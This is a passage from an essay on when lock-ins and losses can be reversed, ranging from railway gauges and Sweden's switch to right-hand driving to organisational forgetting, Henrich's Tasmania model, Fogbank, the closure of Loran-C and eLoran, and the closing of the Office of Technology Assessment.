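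Puffert thinks the two sides are partly talking past each other. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that nobody can remedy if it is inefficient, so they do not dispute the finding that remedies are scarce. He also points out that the three degrees do not account for some people gaining while others lose.

That omission matters, because the people who pay for a switch may not be the people who gain from it. Suppose one of the ten hospitals has old scanners and would have to spend $120,000 to convert. The group still gains, since the benefits total $900,000 and the costs $390,000. But the hospital with the old scanners loses $30,000, while each of the others gains $60,000. The others could easily compensate it. If they don't, it has good reason to obstruct the change, and an outsider who looks only at the totals won't see why.

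The supplier of the old format may lose even more. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) conclude that incompatible products are often more profitable than compatible ones, especially for dominant firms, and that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. In such cases, a company created part of the reversal cost because it was profitable to do so. That expense is a poor reason to call the lock-in efficient, since a rule requiring compatible formats might have removed much of it.

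Future people have no say in the decision. If each hospital's board looks only six years ahead, the extra $4,500 a year from converting all ten hospitals together is worth about $22,800 to each hospital today. That is less than the $30,000 conversion cost, so every board votes against a joint conversion. Later boards and patients would have gained for decades, but they can't vote or offer to share the cost. The owners of a private company can sometimes get around this problem by selling the business at a price that reflects its later profits, but a generation can't sell its standards to the next one. Liebowitz and Margolis list unborn parties among the reasons other economists give for expecting such failures, but they reply that when private action can't solve a problem, there may be no other way to solve it.

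David wants governments to ask whether now is the time to intervene in a particular market, rather than look for proof that the market has failed. A universal rule seems wrong to me here, because the right time depends on whether the cost of leaving is rising and how fast.

### How the source of a lock-in affects the cost of leaving

Arthur discussed how an economy can leave a locked-in outcome in his 1988 paper "Self-Reinforcing Mechanisms in Economics", which Moros summarises in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, a set of notes on Arthur's collected papers. Arthur measures how firmly an outcome is locked in by the minimum cost of moving the economy to another one. The difficulty of leaving depends on whether the advantages of the old technology carry over to the new one. Advantages from coordination often do, while those from learning or specialised equipment usually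 don't.

In Arthur's example of a market that picks the worse technology, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After a hundred people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to the next person, and B is still worth 4.

Suppose first that these gains come entirely from having other users, as with a telephone network. If all hundred people move to B on the same day, B is immediately worth 34 to the next adopter. The move requires only new equipment and the effort of agreeing on a day.

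Suppose instead that the gains come from experience, because engineers learn from each machine in service how to build a better one. A hundred users who abandon A bring no experience of B with them. The next person to adopt B gets 4, the one after gets 4.3, and B does not overtake A until 54 people have adopted it. Together, those 54 would receive about 435 less than they would have from A, and somebody would have to make up the difference. If the society waits until two hundred people have adopted A, B needs 87 early adopters and the shortfall grows to about 1,140. Castaldi and Dosi note that under increasing returns of this kind, the cost of switching can grow without limit, even when the alternative is better.

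The same reasoning applies to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. It can switch to another AI system that uses the same file format and still exchange scans with neighbouring hospitals from the first day. But if it gives up AI altogether after its radiologists have lost the skill of reading scans, no agreement with those hospitals will restore the skill.

Most real cases have several sources of lock-in. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, give the example of the combustion engine, which engineers have improved for decades and which also depends on filling stations and a system for delivering fuel. They add that changes in relative prices can lower the cost of switching, and argue that lock-in can be escaped more often than economists assume, particularly when new products keep entering the competition.

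When coordination is the main obstacle, users mostly need certainty about what others prefer. According to Moros, Arthur held that users will each decide independently to switch if they are certain that the others also prefer the alternative. Without that certainty, they hesitate because few people dare to move first.

### The Southern railways in 1886 and Sweden in 1967

For much of the nineteenth century, most railways in the American South had their rails 5 feet apart, while the standard in the North was 4 feet 8½ inches. Workers had to unload freight cars or change their wheels where the gauges met. Puffert explains that a railway is reluctant to convert unless its neighbours do too, because converting alone would only move the change of gauge from one end of its line to the other.

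The Illinois Central nevertheless converted its line to New Orleans in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. Both could then exchange cars with the North, which put their Southern competitors at a disadvantage. In February 1886 the remaining broad-gauge companies met in Atlanta and agreed to convert on 31 May and 1 June.

The Southern railroads prepared for months. Crews drove a new row of spikes into the ties in advance, so that on the day they only had to pull the old spikes from one rail, push the rail three inches inwards, and fasten it down again. Tens of thousands of workers converted about 11,500 miles of track in some 36 hours, and workshops across the South altered the wheels of locomotives and cars. The companies paid for labour, spikes, wheels and two days of lost traffic, but they kept their rails, bridges and stations, so the change cost far less than rebuilding the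 lines. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, which was close enough to the standard for Northern cars to use. Maintenance crews removed the last half inch over the following years.

Sweden took much longer to decide to drive on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, largely because Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. A state commission then spent four years preparing. Road crews installed new signs and signals and covered them until they were needed, and bus companies bought new vehicles or cut doors into the right-hand side of old ones.

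From one in the morning on 3 September 1967, the Swedish government banned all but essential traffic. At 4:50, drivers still on the road had to stop, cross carefully to the right-hand side, and wait there until five. Larger cities closed their streets for longer so that workers could rebuild junctions. Accidents fell at first, presumably because nervous drivers took more care, but returned to their usual level within about two years.

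Arthur's distinction fits both cases well. Nearly all the benefit of a common gauge or a rule of the road comes from coordination, and that benefit survived the change. By the morning of 3 September, Swedes gained as much from all driving on the right as they had the day before from all driving on the left. Most of the 600 million kronor went on specialised equipment, such as buses and traffic signals, that was built for one side of the road and unsuited to the other.

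A gradual change would have been cheaper to organise but awkward to live with. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, records that Austria and Italy each kept both left-hand and right-hand driving for a transitional period in the 1920s and 1930s. Two rules can work for a while if each applies in its own region, but not on the same street.

### Why some reversible lock-ins last

The Southern railways and Sweden both had a known alternative, which their neighbours used every day. They also had the necessary skills. Track gangs moved rails as part of their ordinary work, and Swedish drivers only had to change a habit. In both cases somebody could also set a date for the change. Sweden's parliament could overrule the voters, and the Southern railway companies, which already cooperated on freight rates, could agree on a date. Because both reversals succeeded, they are better evidence of what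 a reversal needs than of how often one happens.

A group can stay with a format that every member wants to leave if the members don't agree on a replacement. Suppose five of the ten hospitals would convert only to one new format and the other five only to another. Each hospital can then expect at most four others to convert with it, which is one too few to make switching worthwhile while the other five keep the old format. So all ten keep it.

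The Australian colonies built their main railway lines to three different gauges. Converting them to standard gauge was the obvious remedy, and it was never a difficult engineering problem. The country also had plenty of skilled workers. A royal commission recommended the conversion in 1921, but the states and the federal government could not agree on who should pay, and for a long time nobody could set a date. Passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962, and much of Queensland and Victoria still uses other gauges.

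Better incentives may not be enough to substitute for such an authority. In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) simulate Arthur's model with 20,000 adopters. Once one technology had won, changing the strength of the network effects, even by a factor of ten or more, usually failed to dislodge it. When a change was large enough to dislodge it, the market often switched entirely to the other technology. They argue that breaking out generally takes a third force besides technology and the market, such as government policy. However, the simulations leave out contracts and other private agreements, and the Southern railways made their switch through such an agreement.

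Governments can also help keep a technology in place. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding Carbon lock in*, argues that fossil fuels persist because technologies and institutions have developed around each other, which slows the spread of carbon-saving alternatives even when they appear to have both environmental and economic advantages. No single body can set a date for the whole world to switch from fossil fuels, and many governments that could set one for their own country depend on the industries they would have to change.

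A lock-in of this kind is practically irreversible because, although people could end it, nobody is expected to. But Castaldi and Dosi list several things that can break a lock-in without anyone planning it, including invasion, the spread of practices from abroad, and radical new inventions. A new invention seldom takes people back to the alternative they gave up. DVDs and then streaming replaced VHS, and hardly anyone returned to Betamax, although Sony kept making the recorders until 2002 and the cassettes until 2016.

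## How knowledge is lost and when it can be recovered

An engineer who wanted to build a Betamax recorder today could take an old one apart and read the service manual. Replacing the people who ran Sony's production line would be harder, because they knew things that no manual contains. How much their absence matters depends on what they knew and whether anyone else could work it out.

### Why documents are often not enough

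Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and example without fully writing it down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the term, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and a beginner who memorised a correct explanation would still fall off at the first attempt.

Laboratory science depends on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was in the journals, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that help. One laser did not work until its builder shortened a wire. Earlier builders had kept theirs short without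 knowing that it mattered.

Better record-keeping is only a partial remedy, as the wire example shows, because people can't write down a detail they haven't noticed. Authors also leave out what every reader of their own time knows but later readers may not. Documents still make a lost practice much easier to recover, because they give people a rough idea of what to try.

### How fast organisations forget

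Factories usually need less labour for each unit as they build more units. Economists once assumed that this experience, once gained, was permanent. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested the assumption on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They used a model in which experience can fade:

E(t) = λ × E(t−1) + q(t)

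Here E(t) is a yard's stock of experience in month t, measured in ships, and q(t) is the number of ships it builds that month. λ is the fraction of the previous month's experience that the yard retains, so a yard with a λ of 1 loses none.

Argote and her colleagues estimated that the yards lost between 15 and 25 percent of their experience each month. C. Lanier Benkard, who studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner in a 2000 article, found a loss of about 4 percent a month. If production stops for a year, q is zero and the fraction of experience that remains is λ¹². The last column below assumes that every doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20 percent, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing.

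| Estimate | Retained each month | Left after a year without production | Labour per unit, compared with before the stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, fastest loss | 75% | 3% | 3.0 times |
| Liberty ships, slowest loss | 85% | 14% | 1.9 times |
| L-1011 airliner | 96% | 61% | 1.2 times |

Fast forgetting also implies fast relearning. At the fastest rate of loss, a yard that builds ten ships a month never has more than 40 ships' worth of experience, because at that level it forgets ten ships' worth every month. After an idle year it would have about 1.3 ships' worth left, and after another year of building ten a month it would have nearly 39. In this model a firm can always recover, at a price, but this depends on the assumption that the firm still has plans, tools and people who know where to begin.

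Later researchers have found much less forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships that the yards built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour for a while, which can look like forgetting. His estimates of the rate of forgetting were far lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that it "may well be zero".

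The aircraft estimate is open to a similar objection. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas. During strikes there and at Lockheed, supervisors took over on the production line, and costs rose only slightly around each strike before returning to normal. Strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes explained much of the cost increase that others had attributed to forgetting. The three economists had no data on shortages at Lockheed and used a substitute measure, so their case is weaker for Lockheed's L-1011 than for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. Even so, the rates in the table are probably too high.

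How much knowledge a firm loses also depends on whether experienced people stay. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, followed individual paramedics through ambulance calls for injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Ambulance companies lost experience because paramedics' skills faded and because new paramedics replaced experienced ones. The effect of turnover was twice as large. If the same holds in other industries, a firm that keeps its skilled staff through an idle year will have much less to relearn than one that dismisses them.

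### Henrich's model of skill loss in small populations

A firm that has lost its experts can often hire others. An isolated society cannot, and it may lose a skill even though people never stop practising it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains how this could happen with a model in which N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most copies are worse than the original. But a few learners surpass their teacher through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. In each generation, the average level of skill, z, changes by

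Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how much the copies vary, ε is a constant of about 0.577, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − ε).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 1 for two skills, and that α is 5 for the simpler one and 8 for the more complex one.

| Skill | Learners needed to maintain it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
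|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (α = 5) | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| Complex (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, people keep getting better at the simple skill while the complex one deteriorates. The decline stops once they replace the complex skill with one easy enough for 800 learners to maintain. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69 to the change in skill per year or generation, whatever the starting number, so a few hundred people make a large difference to a small society and almost none to a big one.

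Henrich designed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, and early visitors wrote that the islanders refused fish with disgust. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excludes children and older people, and assumes that men and women practised different crafts, which leaves about 800 learners for each craft.

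Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as capable as anyone else and had too few people to learn from. Some archaeologists have suggested instead that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because seals were better food and grease protected the skin well enough. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and had sewn capes, fishing nets, and bows and arrows. They had also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools were disappearing, as his model predicts for simpler skills.

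### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and Henrich's reading of the evidence. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, those skills should have declined first.

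They object to the model's account of how people learn. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. If everybody copies only a parent, or copies whatever is most common, population size does not affect the level of skill. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. Or they may accept the decline, since a group that gets worse at net fishing can keep using its nets and eat fewer fish.

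Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original article had already accounted for learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p, but the number of learners needed stays the same. With a p of 0.1, the complex skill in the table still declines, but by 0.07 per generation instead of 0.74. The effect disappears only if everyone copies only their parents.

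Field evidence doesn't settle whether population size affects the complexity of tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as a risky environment. Only two found that size mattered. Both looked at food-producing societies, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the hypothesis may work better for such societies than for hunter-gatherers. Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies used census figures, when the theory is about the number of people who share information, including neighbours.

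Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, show that how quickly a population loses cultural variety depends on how evenly influence is spread, as well as on the population's size. If a few teachers train everybody, a large population can lose variety as quickly as a much smaller one. They also calculate that a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to 10 people ten generations earlier would behave like a stable population of about 92.

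Experiments have also given mixed results on whether larger groups are better at preserving and improving techniques. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, larger groups were better at preserving a complicated design for a fishing net. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when people could study only one earlier plane, and not when they could study two or four. The extra examples may have been too much to remember.

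Henrich's model has held up better than its application to Tasmania. Krist Vaesen's own earlier simulations, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), gave much the same result with a different distribution of skill, although the risk of loss was somewhat lower. The model shows how a skill could decay while people are still using it. It is doubtful that this happened in Tasmania, since Henrich and colleagues left the archaeological evidence to a separate paper and did not answer the point about bone tools in their reply.

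Even if Henrich is right, the loss of fishing was not truly irreversible. The fish, wood and plant fibre were still there, and somebody could have reinvented the fishing spear or the net, though it seems nobody did in nearly four thousand years.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Industrial countries have far more people than Henrich's model requires, but they divide knowledge among specialists, so very few people may know a given skill. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated two populations of 800 people, each with about 2,500 tools. One was a single group, and the other was split into ten guilds that shared no knowledge. When the populations rose and fell between 600 and 1,000, the number of tools ranged from 2,140 to 2,850 in the undivided population and from 1,520 to 3,580 in the one with guilds. In a separate run,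 a guild of ten people at one point lost all its tools.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, to some extent, uninvent nuclear weapons, although people often say this is impossible. They had interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described their work as a matter of judgement that newcomers took years to learn from older colleagues. Some of the countries that followed the United States had spies in the American project or scientists who had worked on it, yet they still needed years to produce a weapon of their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that these countries had partly reinvented the weapon, because copying alone was not enough.

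If all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the tacit knowledge would disappear with the last designers. The physics would still be in textbooks, and everyone would know that such weapons had worked. A government that wanted them back would have to repeat some of the original research, which would give other countries more time to notice.

The historical evidence for this is hard to interpret. The later programmes also had to build new industries and obtain scarce materials, so their delays don't show how long they spent acquiring skill. Reinventing something is also easier than inventing it, because the second group knows from the start that a solution exists. Better computers might replace some of the judgement that the designers described.

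A political difficulty seems to me more serious than any of these. Governments that did not trust each other would each want to keep a few designers in practice, and inspectors can't check what a person knows the way they can count warheads. At best, then, uninvention would make a return to nuclear weapons slower and more expensive, which would be the purpose of the policy.

### Fogbank and celestial navigation

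The United States accidentally lost some of its knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. In 1989, the government stopped making a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that was used in some warheads. About a decade later, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish a type called the W76. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the agency spent almost $70 million on the production problems. The first refurbished warheads, due in September 2007, were delayed by a year.

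Missing records were only part of the problem. According to an account Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009, the old process had depended on something that its original workers never recognised and that modern methods had removed. Those workers could not have passed it on even if they had all stayed, just as the laser builders could not have warned others about the wire. The new team eventually found the cause and came to understand the process better than its inventors had. Unlike a chemist trying to match Greek fire, they could tell when they had succeeded, because warheads containing the old material still existed.

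The US Navy recovered a different skill, celestial navigation, much more easily. Navigators using it find a ship's position by measuring how high the sun or stars are above the horizon. The Naval Academy cut back its teaching in 1998 because satellite navigation was quicker and more accurate, and the Navy had ended formal instruction by 2006. The Navy began teaching its navigators the skill again in 2011, and the academy followed in 2015, out of concern that an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The academy's first new lessons took only a few hours.

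The Naval Academy went 17 years with little or no teaching of celestial navigation, and the gap in Fogbank production lasted nearly two decades, so time does not explain why Fogbank cost so much more to recover. Sailors had written down their navigation methods for centuries, and publishers still produced the yearly tables of star positions. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and many older officers remembered it. Fogbank had only one maker, and secrecy prevented anyone else from learning the process. A hospital whose radiologists rely on AI would be closer to the Navy's position as long as doctors elsewhere still read scans themselves.

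A few hours of lessons restored only a basic backup, however. An officer who has taken a handful of star sights in class will be slower and less accurate than one who took them every night for years. To restore that older standard across the fleet, the Navy would have to pay for a great deal of practice.

### Which losses people can undo

People could relearn how to make Fogbank because materials behave the same way whether or not anyone remembers the process. For the same reason, people can recover any lost knowledge of regularities in nature by experimenting, although the loss may do serious harm in the meantime.

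In 1795 Britain's Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors, which almost eliminated scurvy. In the 1860s it switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages shorter by then, so few people noticed that the new juice barely worked. When men on polar expeditions fell ill despite drinking it, many doctors decided that fruit had never been the cure, and some blamed tainted meat. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, unexpectedly gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them grain, which made it possible to rediscover the cure. Research could recover the lost knowledge, but the deaths of explorers from scurvy in the meantime were irreversible.

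Mathematics can be rediscovered after the text explaining it is lost, but the text itself can be recovered only if a copy survives. In a work now called *The Method*, the Greek mathematician Archimedes explained how he had found areas and volumes by imagining shapes cut into thin slices and balanced against each other. The work disappeared in the Middle Ages, but European mathematicians developed similar techniques without it in the seventeenth century because they could still work on the same problems. The text was recovered only because a medieval scribe had reused the parchment for a prayer book without completely erasing the old writing, which the Danish scholar Johan Heiberg read in 1906.

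Aristotle's dialogues survive only in fragments. Nobody can recover the rest unless a copy turns up, because we can't learn which words Aristotle chose by studying nature. An unrecorded language is lost for the same reason once nobody speaks it. Linguists can sometimes reconstruct part of such a language from its relatives, but if it has none, they have nothing to compare.

Many traditions combine knowledge that can be rediscovered with knowledge that can't. Anyone with a long bone and a rough stone can make a bone point like those from Rocky Cape. But Tasmanians also taught each other through songs, dances and stories, which Vaesen and colleagues cite as evidence of how much difficult knowledge the Tasmanians had kept. George Augustus Robinson, a colonial official, described some of these in his diaries, and Fanny Cochrane Smith, an Aboriginal woman, recorded several songs on wax cylinders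 in 1899 and 1903. Nobody can work out the words and tunes of songs that were never recorded or passed on.

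## Demolished alternatives and vanished institutions

A society can remember exactly how an old system worked and still be unable to return to it, because the equipment has been scrapped or the organisation that ran it has closed. It can usually pay to replace the equipment, but the organisation is harder to replace because it depends on people trusting each other, which legislation can't create.

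### How the cost of going back grows

A fallback is an older system that people could use again if the current one failed. Its parts disappear at different speeds after it closes. Staff find other jobs within months. Spare parts go to scrap dealers, and the factories that made them turn to other products or shut. Land usually goes last, but once somebody has built houses on a site, anyone restoring the system has to buy land elsewhere. Users also throw away their own equipment.

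Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government switches off a network of radio beacons and leaves it standing. Replacing all the trained staff would cost $4 million, all the transmitters and spares $20 million, and all the masts and sites $60 million. Each year the network loses 30 percent of its remaining staff, 10 percent of its equipment and 3 percent of its sites. A restart costs a further $2 million whenever it happens. After t years, the expected reversal cost in millions of dollars is

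C(t) = 2 + 4(1 − 0.7^t) + 20(1 − 0.9^t) + 60(1 − 0.97^t)

| Years since closure | Restart | Staff | Equipment | Sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | $7.0 million |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | $22.0 million |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 15.8 | $34.7 million |
| 30 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.2 | 35.9 | $61.1 million |

The cost of returning rises by $5 million in the first year, but by only about $1.3 million a year between years 10 and 30. It can never exceed $86 million, the price of rebuilding the whole network, as long as somebody still sells every part. If the government demolishes all the masts in the first year, returning costs about $65 million at the end of that year, more than after three decades of neglect. The formula doesn't include how long rebuilding would take.

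### Loran-C in the United States

Loran-C was a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. A receiver compared the arrival times of pulses from two stations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one pulse took ten microseconds longer to arrive, its station was 3 kilometres farther away. This difference in distance placed a ship somewhere along a curve on the chart. A third station gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed.

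The Global Positioning System (GPS) is far more accurate than Loran and covers the whole world. But its signals come from satellites and are so faint by the time they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. Loran's signals were strong and hard to jam.

In May 2009 President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete. Ocean Navigator reported that closing the 24 stations would save about $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called the larger figure dubious because it left out the cost of shutting down the stations, demolishing them and cleaning up the sites.

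Congress allowed Loran-C to be shut down if the Coast Guard certified that shipping would remain safe and the Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need Loran-C as a backup. Both agencies did so, but the government had not decided whether GPS needed another backup (Inside GNSS, *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*, 2010). The Coast Guard began switching off the signal on 8 February 2010, and in April it demolished a 1,350-foot mast at Port Clarence in Alaska.

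Congress then spent years reconsidering, in laws listed on the US government's GPS website under *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. In October 2010, eight months after the shutdown began, it ordered a study of whether the country needed a backup. In 2014 it temporarily stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling what remained of Loran-C. In December 2018 it told the Secretary of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for the accurate time that telephone networks and power grids get from GPS. But the order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and in the years that followed Congress did not provide the money to build the system.

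Some of the old Loran network was still usable in 2015, when two companies working with the Coast Guard broadcast test signals from a former site at Wildwood, New Jersey. The national service has not returned. Engineers know how to rebuild it and Congress could pay for it, so its loss is irreversible only in practice.

### Britain and South Korea

The proposed successor to Loran-C is enhanced Loran, or eLoran. It uses the same low radio frequencies with modern transmitters, and local stations broadcast corrections to nearby ships. *Prediction of eLoran Performance* (Han et al.) gives a target accuracy of 20 metres or better, 95 percent of the time, within 30 kilometres of a correction station. Loran-C was officially accurate to about 460 metres.

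Britain lost its eLoran navigation service when neighbouring countries closed transmitters it relied on. In 2014 British lighthouse authorities began offering eLoran positions to ships near Dover and several ports on the east coast. France and Norway switched off their transmitters at the end of 2015. According to Inside GNSS's *Republic of Korea (ROK) Leading Global Collaboration on eLoran*, the European network closed in deference to Galileo, the European Union's own satellite system. Britain kept its own transmitter, at Anthorn in north-west England, but a single station can only provide the time, and ships need signals from more than one to work out their position.

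The British government now plans to build its own network. It published a plan for more resilient navigation in October 2023. Inside GNSS reports that the government wants six transmitters and has set aside an initial $93 million, nearly half of what the United States expected to save over five years by closing 24 stations. A notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) estimated that the contract to build and run the network would start in April 2027, more than eleven years after the earlier service ended. France has said it will join. The armed forces are also paying for a portable version. QinetiQ's *Team Elaris wins £6 million contract to prove satellite navigation alternatives* (2026) announced that contract in May 2026, and the government expects a deployable system by April 2028.

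South Korea has come furthest, partly because it never closed its old network. North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS near the border, which gave the South a reason to keep its Loran-C stations at Pohang and Gwangju running. In November 2019 the American company UrsaNav installed a test transmitter near Incheon, according to GPS World's *UrsaNav installs eLoran testbed in South Korea*. Two years later the oceans ministry told Aju News that it planned a network of five transmitters. By June 2025 three were operating, at Pohang, Gwangju and the island of Socheongdo. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *실측치 보정 시뮬레이션 기반 개선된 eLoran 서비스 커버리지 예측*, report that the three transmitters cover the sea off the west coast.

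The expertise had therefore survived in the United States, where a private company could still sell it abroad. South Korea needed only one ministry to act, and it already had two sites with masts and trained crews. Britain would have needed its neighbours to keep their transmitters running in 2015, and it now has to pay to build most of a network.

### What a legislature can re-enact

When a legislature abolishes a public body, it can later restore the legal form by statute, with the same name, powers and board, and fund the same number of posts. But the people who held those posts may have retired or not want to return, and their replacements will need years to learn whom to contact about what.

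A new body can partly recover precedent by reprinting its predecessor's decisions and declaring that it will follow them, though the unwritten habits that guided their use may have been lost when the staff left. Trust takes longest to rebuild, because people trust an auditor or a court for how it has behaved in difficult cases, and a new body hasn't had any yet. It may inherit some goodwill from a respected predecessor or some hostility from a controversial one.

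The US Congress closed two small advisory bodies in the autumn of 1995 but left their statutes in force, and only one of the bodies has reopened.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that its members would not have to rely on the president's experts for advice about new technology. A board of six Republicans and six Democrats, drawn equally from the House and the Senate, oversaw its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 reports and other studies over more than two decades. The office received $21.3 million for its last full year.

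Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, beginning with Congress's own budget. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said it duplicated the work of other agencies and that its reports, which often took 18 months or longer, arrived after Congress had voted. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. A proposal to move about 140 of its 190 jobs to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, failed. The OTA closed in September 1995, and Congress arranged for the disposal of its property.

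The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force. It provides for a board that can summon witnesses, but Congress has appointed nobody to the board since the office closed. To reopen the office, Congress would have to provide money and appoint a board. The board would then choose a director, who would need to hire analysts and find office space.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the OTA closed, and only 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science team, which had published close to 40 by September 2025, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). The GAO has no bipartisan board, and critics say it offers Congress fewer policy options than the OTA did. Its science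 team also competes with the rest of the agency for money. In 2025 a House bill would have cut the GAO's budget by almost half, and the agency's head warned that he would have to curtail the science work. Congress left the cut out of the budget it passed that November.

Supporters have been trying to revive the Office of Technology Assessment since at least 2001, when Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, introduced a bill with 87 cosponsors. A 2016 attempt to give it $2.5 million lost by 179 votes to 223. Supporters came closest in 2019, when the House approved $6 million but the final budget left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes that failure largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments. The review recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the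 Congressional Research Service, and adding a small office under a science adviser.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the reviewers had not evaluated reopening the OTA. They took Congress's investment in the GAO as a sign of what it wanted, and one of them told a hearing that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring the OTA back. This inference is reasonable as political advice, but it makes each failed attempt to revive the OTA a reason not to consider another.

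Support has since narrowed. A bill to modernise the office had 51 cosponsors in the House in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after that. More recent proposals tend not to involve the old office. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), for example, is a draft bill for a new congressional science adviser.

Congress could have started reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with $6 million, but majorities in both chambers would have to vote for the funding in the same year, and they haven't done so in three decades. The loss of the OTA is therefore practically irreversible, although the law that created it was never repealed.

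### The Administrative Conference of the United States

The other body was the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how federal agencies write rules and settle disputes, and recommends improvements. It has a small staff and up to 101 members, nearly all of whom have other jobs as officials, lawyers or professors. Between 1968 and 1995 it made about 200 recommendations, and agencies or Congress adopted most of them at least in part.

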